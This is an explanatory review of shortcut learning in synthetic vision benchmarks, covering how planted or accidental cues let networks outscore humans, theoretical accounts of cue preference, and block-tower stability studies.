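# Shortcut learning in synthetic vision benchmarks: when models beat humans through dataset statistics

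## What a shortcut is, and how one can produce a score above human level

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model solves a test by a rule other than the one the test's designers intended. The rule works on the test's own items, so the model scores well, and on some tests better than people. But when a researcher changes a detail unrelated to the skill being tested, the score drops, sometimes to the level of guessing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from object recognition, language tasks, medical scans and game playing. Computer-generated images are convenient for studying the problem because the researcher knows what went into each picture and can alter it.

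A benchmark is a standard set of test items with known answers. In a synthetic benchmark, a program makes the items, or a person draws them to a fixed scheme. The generator is the program and its rules for choosing what to draw.

### How a generator works

*Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source tool for building generators. The user writes a short script that produces one random scene. The example script lays a floor, adds a light and a camera, and places eight randomly chosen objects, each with a random material and velocity, shifting any that overlap. A physics engine computes how the objects move and collide, and a renderer draws the frames. The script then saves the images along with each object's outline, distance from the camera, path and collisions, so nobody has to label anything by hand. One starting number, the seed, determines all the random choices,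 so running the script many thousands of times with different seeds produces a dataset of different scenes.

Some generators are much simpler. In *Chronological Blindness*, Goswami and Deep (2026) test whether models can judge how far a process has advanced. They drew every image in their benchmark, ChronoSight, with colour gradients and basic shapes. To draw a fruit, the program takes the stage of ripeness as an input and colours an ellipse on a scale from green through yellow to brown, adding brown spots at the late stages. The stage is also the label, so there are no annotator mistakes or disagreements.

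Besides exact labels, synthetic benchmarks offer a large supply of scenes. In *InfiniBench*, Wang, Xue and Gao (2025) present a generator of 3D scenes whose output is "theoretically unlimited", and they also want control over what the scenes contain. To test whether clutter confuses a model, a researcher can add irrelevant objects to a scene without changing the objects the question is about. This is hard to do with collected photographs, because cluttered photographs tend to differ from tidy ones in the room, the lighting and the camera angle as well. In *LychSim*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that vision models now learn mostly from internet images and depend less on synthetic training data. They still consider simulation critically important for evaluation, because it can supply unusual viewpoints and heavily occluded objects on demand, with perfect labels.

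However, a generator applies its sampling rules to every item. If those rules link the answer to an irrelevant property, even by accident, the link affects the whole dataset, and generating more items doesn't dilute it. Goswami and Deep concede something similar about ChronoSight, whose results show whether models recognise features "correlated with temporal stage by construction", a narrower ability than reasoning about time in real photographs. A model could place the fruit correctly by the rule "browner means later". Whether that counts as understanding ripeness or as a trick depends on what the test was meant to measure, so any definition of a shortcut has to take that purpose into account.

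### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues explain the idea with a toy experiment in which they trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, accuracy fell to random guessing because the network had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

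Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules fit the training pictures. They can be sorted by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Most people would sort them by shape, but nothing in the pictures favours that choice, because each rule gives the correct labels. A network that settles on location has therefore made no mistake that the training data could reveal.

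Sorting by shape is the *intended rule* here, the way of solving the task that the designers meant to test. Location is a *cue*, a simple property of an item that predicts the label in the benchmark's data. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that scores well on the benchmark's own data but fails when a regularity unrelated to the intended skill changes. Whether a regularity is "unrelated" is a human judgement, and Geirhos and colleagues write that which solution is intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who wanted a position detector would regard location as the intended rule and shape as the distraction.

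Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four classes, each contained in the one before: all possible rules, rules that solve the training data, rules that also solve new data of the same kind, and the intended rule. The table gives an example from each class that falls outside the next. The memorised list is an illustration added here.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | New pictures, shapes moved |
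|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" whenever there is a white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| A memorised list of the training pictures | works | fails | fails |
| Location (a shortcut) | works | works | fails |
| Shape (the intended rule) | works | works | works |

### Why more test items of the same kind do not help

Machine-learning researchers usually shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing. With a synthetic benchmark, they can also draw new test items from the same generator at the same settings. Both methods produce a *same-distribution test*, also called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. Such a test detects the memorised list but cannot detect the location rule, however many pictures it includes, because location and shape give the same answer on every picture the generator produces at those settings.

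*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, a 2026 paper on language models, states the condition formally. Let f\* be the function the designers want the model to learn and X the set of inputs in the training domain. A shortcut is a rule r such that

r(x) = f\*(x) for every x in X, and r has a shorter description than f\*.

The equality explains why the test can't distinguish r from the intended rule. The difference in length may explain why training arrives at r, since models tend to learn easy rules. Experiments with planted cues have examined this tendency in detail.

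To tell the two rules apart, we need test items on which they disagree. A *controlled distribution shift* provides them by changing one chosen property of the test data while keeping the intended task the same, for instance by putting stars where the moons used to be. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this with robot controllers that receive an instruction in words and an image of the scene. The same-distribution test keeps the pairings of instruction and visual cue from training, while the shifted test changes them so that the cue points to a different task than the instruction. The study also measures how often the robot attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one. This is more informative than a drop in accuracy alone. A model might do badly on shifted images just because they look unfamiliar, but then we would have no particular reason to expect its errors to match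 the cue.

A shift in the test data exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the cue that the shortcut relies on. If the researchers had varied the size of the stars and moons but not their positions, they would have caught a network that counted white pixels but missed one that used location.

### When the shortcut scores higher than the intended rule

In the toy experiment, a model could get a perfect score using either shape or location. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally good scores on held-out data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed equally well on the ordinary test but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them.

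D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which a cue carries information about the label that the intended features lack. A model that uses the cue then scores higher than any model that uses only the intended features, so choosing models by their scores favors the shortcut. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had used it to mark the lesions they judged cancerous.

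Some recent definitions cover only the structural kind. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none once the model is in use. Location in the toy experiment would not qualify, since shape already determines the label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. The broader definition given above covers both kinds, and both matter when comparing models with people. A person who follows the intended rule may still make mistakes through inattention or because the task is hard, and a model that uses an easily read cue can then score higher.

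### The arithmetic

Divide the items of a benchmark into two groups. On *matched* items the cue points to the right answer, and on *conflict* items it points to a wrong one. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, use the terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" for the same division. If a share p of the items is matched, then

accuracy = p × (accuracy on matched items) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on conflict items).

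In an invented benchmark of 1,000 items with p = 0.95, a model gets 98% of matched items and 10% of conflict items right. That is 931 of the 950 matched items and 5 of the 50 conflict items, for a total of 936, or 93.6%. If the *human baseline*, the accuracy of a stated group of people under stated conditions, is 85%, the model leads by 8.6 percentage points, and a leaderboard would list it as better than human.

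If the generator instead produces matched and conflict items in equal numbers (p = 0.5), the same model keeps its accuracy on each kind of item, but its overall score is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 10 = 54%. People who ignore the cue do equally well on both kinds and stay at 85%, so the model's 8.6-point lead becomes a 31-point deficit. The two scores are equal at p ≈ 0.852. The model scores higher above that share of matched items and people score higher below it, so the ranking depends on how the generator is set.

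The formula also gives the score of a model with none of the intended skill. A rule that only follows the cue gets every matched item right and every conflict item wrong, so its accuracy equals p. On the invented benchmark it would score 95%, ahead of both the people and the more mixed model. With two possible answers and p below one half, the same rule does worse than a coin toss. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) derives a similar dependence for a simple mathematical model, in which the same learned shortcut can be harmless on one family of test data and fail on another, depending on how well the cue agrees with the answer there.

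Cognitive scientists describe this gap by distinguishing *performance* from *competence*. Performance is what a system is observed to do, here its score, and competence is the knowledge or ability that the score is supposed to indicate. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that people and machines can perform alike for different reasons. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who lacks the competence but passes by cheating, and one who has it but fails because of anxiety. The horse Clever Hans, famous in Germany in the early 1900s for seemingly doing sums, was responding to his questioners' small involuntary movements.

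### Measured cases

Colored MNIST, an experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), resembles the invented example but uses real images. The researchers gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and those from 5 to 9 another. They then flipped the label at random for a quarter of the images, so even someone who read every digit correctly could score only 75%. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images.

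A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. The same kind of network, given greyscale images, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. No people took this test, but someone who read every digit correctly would have scored about 75% on both sets, roughly 12 points below the colour-using network on the training data and almost 58 points above it on the test data. Predicting from colour alone would score 80% and 90% in the two training settings, both above 75%, so memorised training images cannot account for the network's lead.

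An unremarkable average can also hide a weakness. Mertia and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image features of CLIP, a large pretrained model, and tested it on UrbanCars, a benchmark of vehicle pictures with two planted cues, the background and an accompanying object. The classifier scored 81.18% overall. Its accuracy in the worst group was 68.55% when they grouped the images by background, 65.32% when they grouped them by object, and 38.71% when they grouped them by both. A researcher who knew about only one cue would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

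### Do people really ignore the cue?

The worked example assumes that they do, and Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested that assumption in *Feature blindness*. They taught people and a neural network to sort artificial figures made of coloured patches into five categories. In one set of experiments, overall shape predicted the category for 80% of the training images, while a second feature predicted it for all of them. Depending on the experiment, that feature was the location of a single patch, the colour of one segment or the average size of the patches.

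The network came to rely almost exclusively on the second feature, while the human participants, 25 per experiment, continued to rely on shape. On figures that had the second feature but no coherent shape, human accuracy was between 18% and 24%, where guessing gives 20%. In a follow-up with no shape cue, the researchers told people which feature to look for and gave them more time, but those who had to use patch location or segment colour still did no better than chance. For cues this small and local, a flat human line at 85% is a reasonable idealisation.

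Human accuracy also depends on p when people can hardly miss the cue. When the second feature was the colour of the whole figure, 18 of the 25 participants went by colour. A baseline measured on the original items therefore does not apply to a balanced set, and the researchers have to test people again on the new items.

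## Images with a planted cue: why networks take the easier rule

The stars-and-moons experiment was easy to interpret because the researchers had planted the location cue themselves. Other researchers have since varied how often a planted cue is right and how easily a network can pick it up. Their experiments show when a network uses the cue instead of the intended rule, and suggest why.

### Shapes and textures

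Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, built images from four shapes and four textures and trained networks to name the shape. Each shape has a texture of its own. With probability p an image gets that texture, and otherwise it gets one of the other three. When p is 1/4 the texture carries no information about the shape, and when p is 1 it gives the shape away every time. In general, with K classes, the texture carries

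I = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

bits of information about the label. For four classes that is 0 bits at p = 0.25, about 0.79 at p = 0.75 and 2 at p = 1.

SmallCNN is a small convolutional network, which passes the same filters over every part of an image. MiniViT is a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how they relate to each other. After training on data with a strong texture cue, SmallCNN was 89.4% accurate on matched items and 5.6% accurate on conflict items, where guessing would give 25%. It predicted the shape associated with the texture on 87.9% of conflict items, so nearly all its errors there followed the planted cue. MiniViT scored 100.0% on matched items and 3.8% on conflict items, and it followed the texture on 93.7% of conflict items.

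The researchers then changed which images the networks trained on first. When SmallCNN started with randomly textured images, its conflict accuracy rose to 0.812, while its matched accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.877. MiniViT reached 0.643 on conflict items after starting with a mixture of images that emphasised structure. Since the two networks started with different images, we can't tell from these figures which architecture is easier to correct.

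In another experiment, Park and colleagues drew textures onto the strokes of handwritten digits. They trained simple classifiers on ten fixed image representations, ranging from raw pixels to the features of large pretrained networks. Average conflict accuracy was 0.589 when the texture was uninformative (p = 0.10, since there are ten digits). It fell to 0.383 at p = 0.75, where a quarter of the training images contradict the texture rule, and to 0.005 at p = 1, where none do. Degrading the images was a poor substitute for such counterexamples. At p = 1, classifiers trained on degraded images reached only 0.038.

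Later training can also quickly erase a network's initial resistance to a shortcut. The same researchers laid textures over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and trained two networks from scratch. Conflict accuracy was 0.305 after training at p = 0.10 and 0.088 after training at p = 0.75. They then fine-tuned the networks (trained them further) on images with a highly predictive texture. After one pass through those images, the first network's conflict accuracy fell from 0.305 to 0.047. After 48 passes, conflict accuracy was zero regardless of the initial training. Researchers often fine-tune a model on a benchmark's own training items before testing it, so a model that hadn't learned the shortcut before could learn it at that stage.

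### Useful cues and easy cues

Which cue a network uses depends on more than how often the cue is right. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets of computer-drawn shapes and photographs of faces in which several cues were equally useful. The networks still favoured simple cues such as colour. Far more of the possible settings of the networks' weights gave solutions based on the preferred cues than on the others, so training may be more likely to reach one of them.

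In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated each item from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was no more reliable. They embedded both in a list of 100 numbers, multiplying the shortcut by a larger factor than the core feature to make it more available.

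When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When its availability was amplified enough, they did so even though it was the worse predictor. Deeper networks showed a larger bias. Hermann and colleagues measured this bias against the statistically optimal classifier, which also partly uses the shortcut feature because it helps predict the label.

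The effect also appeared in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features, and made the circle cover four times as much of the image as the square. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, was biased towards the circle even when the square predicted the label better. A generator that gives an irrelevant object more pixels than the relevant one may therefore lead a network to learn a shortcut, even if the irrelevant object is not the better predictor.

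### The kernel account

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains the preference through the speed of learning. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures, for every pair of images, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. When this value is large, learning the answer for one image largely determines the network's answer for the other.

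Suppose we put these numbers in a table with a row and a column for each training image. Certain patterns of answers across the images, the table's *eigenvectors*, have the convenient property that training changes each one independently of the rest. Each comes with an *eigenvalue* λ, which sets its speed:

remaining error = initial error × e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate and t the training time. An *eigenfunction* is the same idea extended from the training images to all possible images. The formula holds for an infinitely wide network trained on squared error, in which the kernel stays constant during training.

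The next step is to find out which patterns have large eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues model a biased dataset as a set of round clouds of points, or clusters. Most images lie in clusters where the cue agrees with the label, and a few lie in clusters where it doesn't. They analyse a linear network, whose output is just a weighted sum of the pixel values. Let π be the share of images in a cluster, ‖μ‖ the distance of its centre from the origin, and σ² the average scatter of points within clusters. If the centres lie at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue belonging to a cluster is

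λ = σ² + π‖μ‖².

A bigger cluster has a larger eigenvalue, so the network learns its direction faster. In an invented example, one cluster holds 95% of the images and another 5%, both centres are at distance 1, and σ² is 0.05, which gives eigenvalues of 1.00 and 0.10. When ηt reaches 5, 0.7% of the error remains for the large cluster's pattern and 61% for the small one's.

Longer training would remove both errors on the training images, but Lim and colleagues show that an imbalance remains in the finished network. The weight that it gives to a cluster's direction has size

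w = π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²),

which is 0.95 for the large cluster in the example and 0.50 for the small one. If the points had no scatter, both weights would be 1. The lasting preference therefore comes from the combination of unequal cluster sizes and scatter.

A rival explanation is based on the *margin*, the distance by which the network's output lies on the right side of the decision boundary. Common training methods keep increasing this distance, which can favour a shortcut. Lim and colleagues prove that when a penalty strongly limits the margins, the relative weights approach those of a network trained on squared error, which still has the imbalance, so margins can contribute but can't be the only cause.

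Lim and colleagues prove all three results for linear networks on clustered data. The result about speed also assumes infinite width, while the one about the finished network does not. For more complex networks, they have only observations. In a small convolutional network, the features with the largest eigenvalues responded to a patch added to the corner of digit images, and to the background in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures where the background usually matches the type of bird. In ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut aligned better with the kernel's top features than the true labels did.

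Some of these differences are small. On Waterbirds, ResNet-18's predictions agreed with the shortcut labels about 83% of the time and with the true labels about 82%. Some agreement with the shortcut labels is unsurprising, because the researchers chose them by looking at the network's test predictions. The measure also missed one shortcut when a stronger one was present. Earlier training can reverse the tendency that the kernel account explains. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats, with fur colour as the cue, the shortcut labels aligned better in a network without pretraining, but the true labels aligned better in one pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes both animals.

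The account by Lim and colleagues also seems to conflict with that of Hermann and colleagues, who proved in their own kernel analysis that linear networks have no availability bias. But Hermann and colleagues varied how strongly a feature appears in each input, whereas Lim and colleagues varied how many inputs carry it. Hermann and colleagues also assumed very little scatter, and the lasting imbalance that Lim and colleagues describe disappears without scatter.

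They did find a bias in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. This result relies on an approximation to the kernel in which the feature with the larger product of scale and predictive strength has more influence. Under this approximation, a feature that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is about 1.24 times as large.

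### A proof for a nonlinear network

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) goes beyond linear networks to analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained in the ordinary way, without replacing it by a kernel. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the planted cue, which equals the label except on conflict items, which make up a share λ of all items (λ no longer denotes an eigenvalue).

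Early in training, the network's responses to the cue and to the intended combination each grow at a rate proportional to their current size. The response to the cue gets an initial push about √d times larger and soon dominates. Once the network classifies the matched items confidently, they contribute little to further learning, and the response to the intended combination almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on matched items and 0 on conflict items. This happens even when the training would be enough to learn the intended rule without the cue.

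The proof requires conflict items to become vanishingly rare as d grows. When their share stays fixed, the evidence comes from simulations with 100 numbers per input and ten neurons. There the intended rule could still emerge, at around step 500 of training, though some neurons kept responding to the cue. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, the intended feature grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln[(1 − λ)/λ],

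which is about 0.40 when 10% of items are conflict items and 0.09 when 1% are. Rare counterexamples slow the learning of the intended rule but do not rule it out. That fits the textured digits, where accuracy fell most sharply once the training data had no counterexamples left.

### Does a larger network help?

A more powerful network may still rely on a simple cue. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) compared two networks of very different capacity on handwritten digits with a planted colour cue. The small one, softmax regression, computes a single weighted sum of the pixels for each possible answer. The large one, ResNet-56, has 56 layers. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

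| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary digits | Trained and tested on coloured digits | Trained on coloured, tested on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 0.908 | 0.970 | 0.617 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.384 |

When trained on ordinary digits, ResNet-56 was clearly more accurate than smaller networks. But when trained on digits with a colour cue, it lost more accuracy after the cue was removed, so extra capacity does not protect a network from a shortcut.

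This comparison doesn't show that larger networks are always worse, because the two networks differ in kind as well as in size. The results also varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 0.082 for the small network and 0.128 for the large one. In a second experiment, Dagaev and colleagues planted a texture for each of the 200 categories in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Both networks then scored near chance on ordinary photographs, 0.007 for the small one and 0.005 for the large one. The depth experiments by Hermann and colleagues are better evidence about size, since they changed depth while holding the data fixed. But they used small networks on artificial data, and the dog and cat result suggests that what a network has already learned can matter a lot.

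Dagaev and colleagues also used the small network to check for shortcuts. If it scores almost as well as the large one, as it did on the coloured digits, the dataset may contain a shortcut. They then planted a cue in 30% of the training images for pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, and used each network's confidence in the right answer to pick out the images with the cue. The small network's confidence identified them with about 91% accuracy, while the large network's gave 70%, no better than labelling every image as free of the cue. A high score from the small network doesn't prove that a dataset contains a shortcut, however, since it also scored 0.908 on ordinary digits with no planted colour.

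### Frequency shortcuts

Some cues, such as *frequency shortcuts*, are hard for people to notice. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying overall light and dark and high frequencies carrying fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that a network uses to recognise a class. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) generated four datasets, each with four classes of tiny images. In each dataset, one class contained waves from a single band of frequencies. ResNet-18 generally learned that class first, even when its band was the highest. Earlier work on predicting continuous quantities had found that networks learn low frequencies first, but here the order depended on which frequencies best separated the classes.

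The researchers then looked for frequency shortcuts in photographs from ten ImageNet categories. For each category they removed frequencies one at a time, ranked them by how much the network's error grew, and kept only the top 5%. ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras when only the zebra frequencies were left, but it also called about 12% of the other pictures zebras. The larger ResNet-50 depended much less on this shortcut but had one for airliners. Training on restyled pictures, a method meant to discourage reliance on texture, produced a strong shortcut for Siamese cats. The network labelled 55% of the other pictures as Siamese cats when only the frequencies for that category were left.

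Wang and colleagues also built a new test from paintings, sketches, toys and other depictions of related categories. ResNet-18 recognised only 3% of the horses, which have a zebra's shape without the stripes. It recognised 43% of the fishing vessels, above its average of 37%. The researchers attribute this to textures that fishing vessels share with the container ships in the training set, which would mean the new test left the cue in place for that category. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) extends the search for such cues to datasets with many more classes by testing large blocks of frequencies first, then narrowing to smaller ones.

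### What a planted cue cannot establish

Experiments with planted cues show that networks can take shortcuts and when they tend to, but not whether a particular benchmark contains one. Park and colleagues note that the textures in their CIFAR-10 experiment were artificial, so it provides no evidence about cues that occur naturally in the photographs. Their strongest effects also came from a cue that was always right, and an accidental regularity in a generator may be much weaker. To attribute a high score on an existing benchmark to a shortcut, researchers have to find the regularity in that benchmark's items and show that the score drops when they change it.

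## Block towers: predicting collapse without the physics

Most people can glance at a stack of toy blocks and say whether it looks likely to fall. Psychologists call these quick judgements *intuitive physics*, and researchers now give machines the same task. On computer-generated towers, neural networks have scored far above people. In later experiments with similar towers, researchers found a visual cue that could explain part of this lead.

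### A network that outscored ten people

Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, used a video-game engine to stack two, three or four coloured blocks in random positions. They varied the camera position, lighting and background textures, then simulated what happened. They ran 180,000 simulations, split evenly between stable and unstable towers, and kept 12,288 for testing.

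They also painted four wooden cubes, stacked them by hand in front of a white bedsheet and filmed 493 towers. They held each tower steady with a pole, then quickly pulled the pole away. They did this with stable towers too, so that the pole's presence would not reveal whether a tower would fall.

Their network, PhysNet, received one image of the tower before anything moved. It predicted whether the tower would fall and where each block would be up to four seconds later. Its fall predictions were 89.1% accurate on the synthetic images and 66.7% accurate on the real ones, where guessing would give 50%.

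For comparison, ten people practised on 50 examples with feedback and then judged 100 more without it. PhysNet beat even the best of them on synthetic images and roughly matched the group on real ones. The sample was small, but a later study supports the result for real images. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) reports an average human accuracy of 65.6% on photographs from the same collection.

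The fall from 89.1% to 66.7% is not enough to show a shortcut, because the wooden cubes had small imperfections and Lerer and colleagues did not try to match their physical properties in the simulation. A more informative comparison is between two versions of another network, GoogLeNet, one pretrained on ImageNet photographs and the other trained from scratch. Both scored 86.5% on synthetic towers, but on real ones the pretrained version scored 69.0% and the other 59.2%. The synthetic test therefore couldn't distinguish a network that handled real blocks moderately well from one that barely handled them.

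Lerer and colleagues argued that their networks had learned something about how towers behave. A simple classifier on the raw pixels scored only 52.9% on the synthetic images, so the images had no obvious cue such as overall brightness. After training only on towers of two and four blocks, PhysNet was 84.5% accurate on towers of three, compared with 87.9% when its training included all three heights. When the researchers covered part of an image with a grey patch, the prediction changed most if the patch hid an unstable joint or a block that was holding the tower up.

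These results make it unlikely that PhysNet had memorised whole towers. But a network could pass the same tests by judging each joint separately and ignoring the weight higher up, even though that weight affects whether the tower stands.

### People and networks make different mistakes

*A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments that tested whether such networks judge towers as people do. The researchers trained two standard convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the larger AlexNet, on up to 200,000 images of four-block towers. They also tested a model that estimates each block's position and then simulates the tower 20 times, adding small random errors to the positions and random pushes at the base. This model represents the theory that people run rough physical simulations in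 their heads.

In the first experiment, the networks were much more accurate than people overall. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Stable towers | Unstable towers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0 | 92.9 | 65.5 |
| Simulation model | 40.7 | 99.0 | 70.3 |
| LeNet | 91.3 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| AlexNet, pretrained on ImageNet | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |

People thought that most of the stable towers would fall, and the simulation model made the same kind of mistake. A possible reason is that, in the simulation, a small error in a block's estimated position can easily topple a carefully balanced tower but will rarely keep an unstable one standing. The model's overall accuracy also matched people's, but this is less impressive because Zhang and colleagues chose the amount of noise to produce the match. With no noise, the model was 94.2% accurate.

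People judge unstable towers much more accurately than stable ones, so their score depends on how many unstable towers the test contains. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their generator to make half the towers stable, because placing the blocks uniformly at random would probably make about 75% of them unstable. If people and LeNet kept their accuracy on each kind of tower, people would score 79% and LeNet 90% on a test with 75% unstable towers. LeNet's lead would shrink from 25 points to about 10.

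The second experiment reduced the training data. With 1,000 images, LeNet's accuracy fell to 68.7%, close to human accuracy, but unlike humans, it was still about equally accurate on stable and unstable towers.

For the third experiment, the researchers built stable towers that looked more and more precarious. In the most deceptive set, the blocks were one metre wide, and the centre of mass of those above one block lay 40 centimetres from that block's middle, 10 centimetres short of its edge. People consistently predicted that these towers would fall, while LeNet was 93% accurate. This is evidence that the networks had learned more than a crude rule like "crooked towers fall", which would have failed here.

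The fourth experiment changed the number of blocks. All the networks in this table had trained on 200,000 images of four-block towers.

| | Three blocks | Four blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 50.5 | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| AlexNet | 52.5 | 89.5 | 65.5 |
| AlexNet, pretrained | 51.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Simulation model | 72.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| People | 76.5 | 68.5 | 59.0 |

Taking one block away makes the task easier for people, but it reduced every network's accuracy to chance. The networks had clearly learned a rule that depended on something about four-block towers. They also lost accuracy on five-block towers but still beat people there, so people do not do better under every change. PhysNet's good results on three-block towers suggest that training on more than one height helps. Zhang and colleagues did not identify the feature that their networks relied on, and it cannot be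 inferred from a drop in accuracy.

### Local and global stability

To test a specific cue, a researcher has to know how it can disagree with the physics. *ShapeStacks* (Groth, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) gives the correct rule for a stack with one object at each level. The tower stands if, at every joint, the combined centre of mass of everything above lies over the area where the two objects touch. *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (Fuchs, Groth and colleagues, 2019) calls this *global stability*. It calls a tower *locally stable* if, at every joint, the centre of mass of the block directly above lies over the contact area, ignoring any blocks resting on that block.

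The difference is easiest to see with n identical cubes, each one unit wide and shifted only to the left or right. Let x₁ be the position of the centre of the bottom cube, x₂ that of the cube above it, and so on. The tower is globally stable if, for every cube i below the top one,

|(xᵢ₊₁ + … + xₙ)/(n − i) − xᵢ| < ½,

and locally stable if

|xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ| < ½.

Fuchs and colleagues built towers of four types, covering every combination of the two properties. The positions in the table are invented examples.

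| Type | Positions, from the bottom up | Locally | Globally | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | stable | stable | easy |
| B | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | stable | unstable | hard |
| C | 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | unstable | stable | hard |
| D | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | unstable | unstable | easy |

Tower B falls, even though each cube looks safe because it sticks out only 0.3 beyond the one below, always in the same direction. The upper three cubes have their combined centre at 0.6, past the bottom cube's edge at 0.5. In tower C, the second cube would fall off with nothing on top of it, but the two cubes above bring the combined centre back to 0.4, so the tower stands.

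Local stability gives the right answer for every easy tower and the wrong one for every hard tower, so the easy towers are the matched items for this cue and the hard towers are the conflict items. The dataset contains 1,000 towers of each type, each shown from 16 camera angles, for 64,000 images in total.

Fuchs and colleagues trained Inception-v4, a large convolutional network, to predict global stability. They trained it on all four types, on only the easy towers, or on only the hard towers, and always tested it on all four types. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

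| Training towers | A (easy) | B (hard) | C (hard) | D (easy) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99 | 94 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Easy only | 98 | 65 | 68 | 97 | 82 |
| Hard only | 35 | 67 | 34 | 66 | 51 |

After training on all four types, the network misjudged 2% of easy towers and 6% of hard ones. Local stability did not predict collapse in that training set, because the four types were equally common. The higher error rate on hard towers may mean that the network used local stability anyway, but those towers may also be harder to judge by eye.

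Training on easy towers alone had a much larger effect. The error rate on hard towers rose to about 34%, some 13 times the rate on easy ones. A network that used only local stability would have got every hard tower wrong, but this one got about two thirds of them right. It must have learned part of the correct rule, or some other cue that partly agrees with it.

When the training set contains only hard towers, local stability predicts the answer perfectly in reverse, since locally unstable towers stand and locally stable ones fall. A network that had learned this reversed rule would score 100% on types B and C and 0% on types A and D, which also averages 50%. But Inception-v4 called about two thirds of the towers unstable whatever their type, so it had learned neither the physics nor the reversed rule. Networks evidently do not learn every perfectly predictive regularity, which fits the earlier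 finding that a cue also has to be easy to extract.

### Reading and changing what the network uses

Fuchs and colleagues then intervened on the cue inside the network, using a tool they call a *neural stethoscope*. This is a small side network that takes the main network's internal activity as its input and tries to predict a second property of the tower, such as its local stability. The main network trains on the combined loss

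L = L_main + λ L_side,

where L_main measures its errors about global stability and L_side measures the stethoscope's errors. The stethoscope itself always trains to reduce L_side.

The number λ determines how the stethoscope affects the main network. When λ is zero, the stethoscope reads from the main network without changing it, and its accuracy indicates how accessible the information is. When λ is positive, the main network learns to make the information easier to read, which promotes its use, and when λ is negative, it learns to make the stethoscope fail, which suppresses the information.

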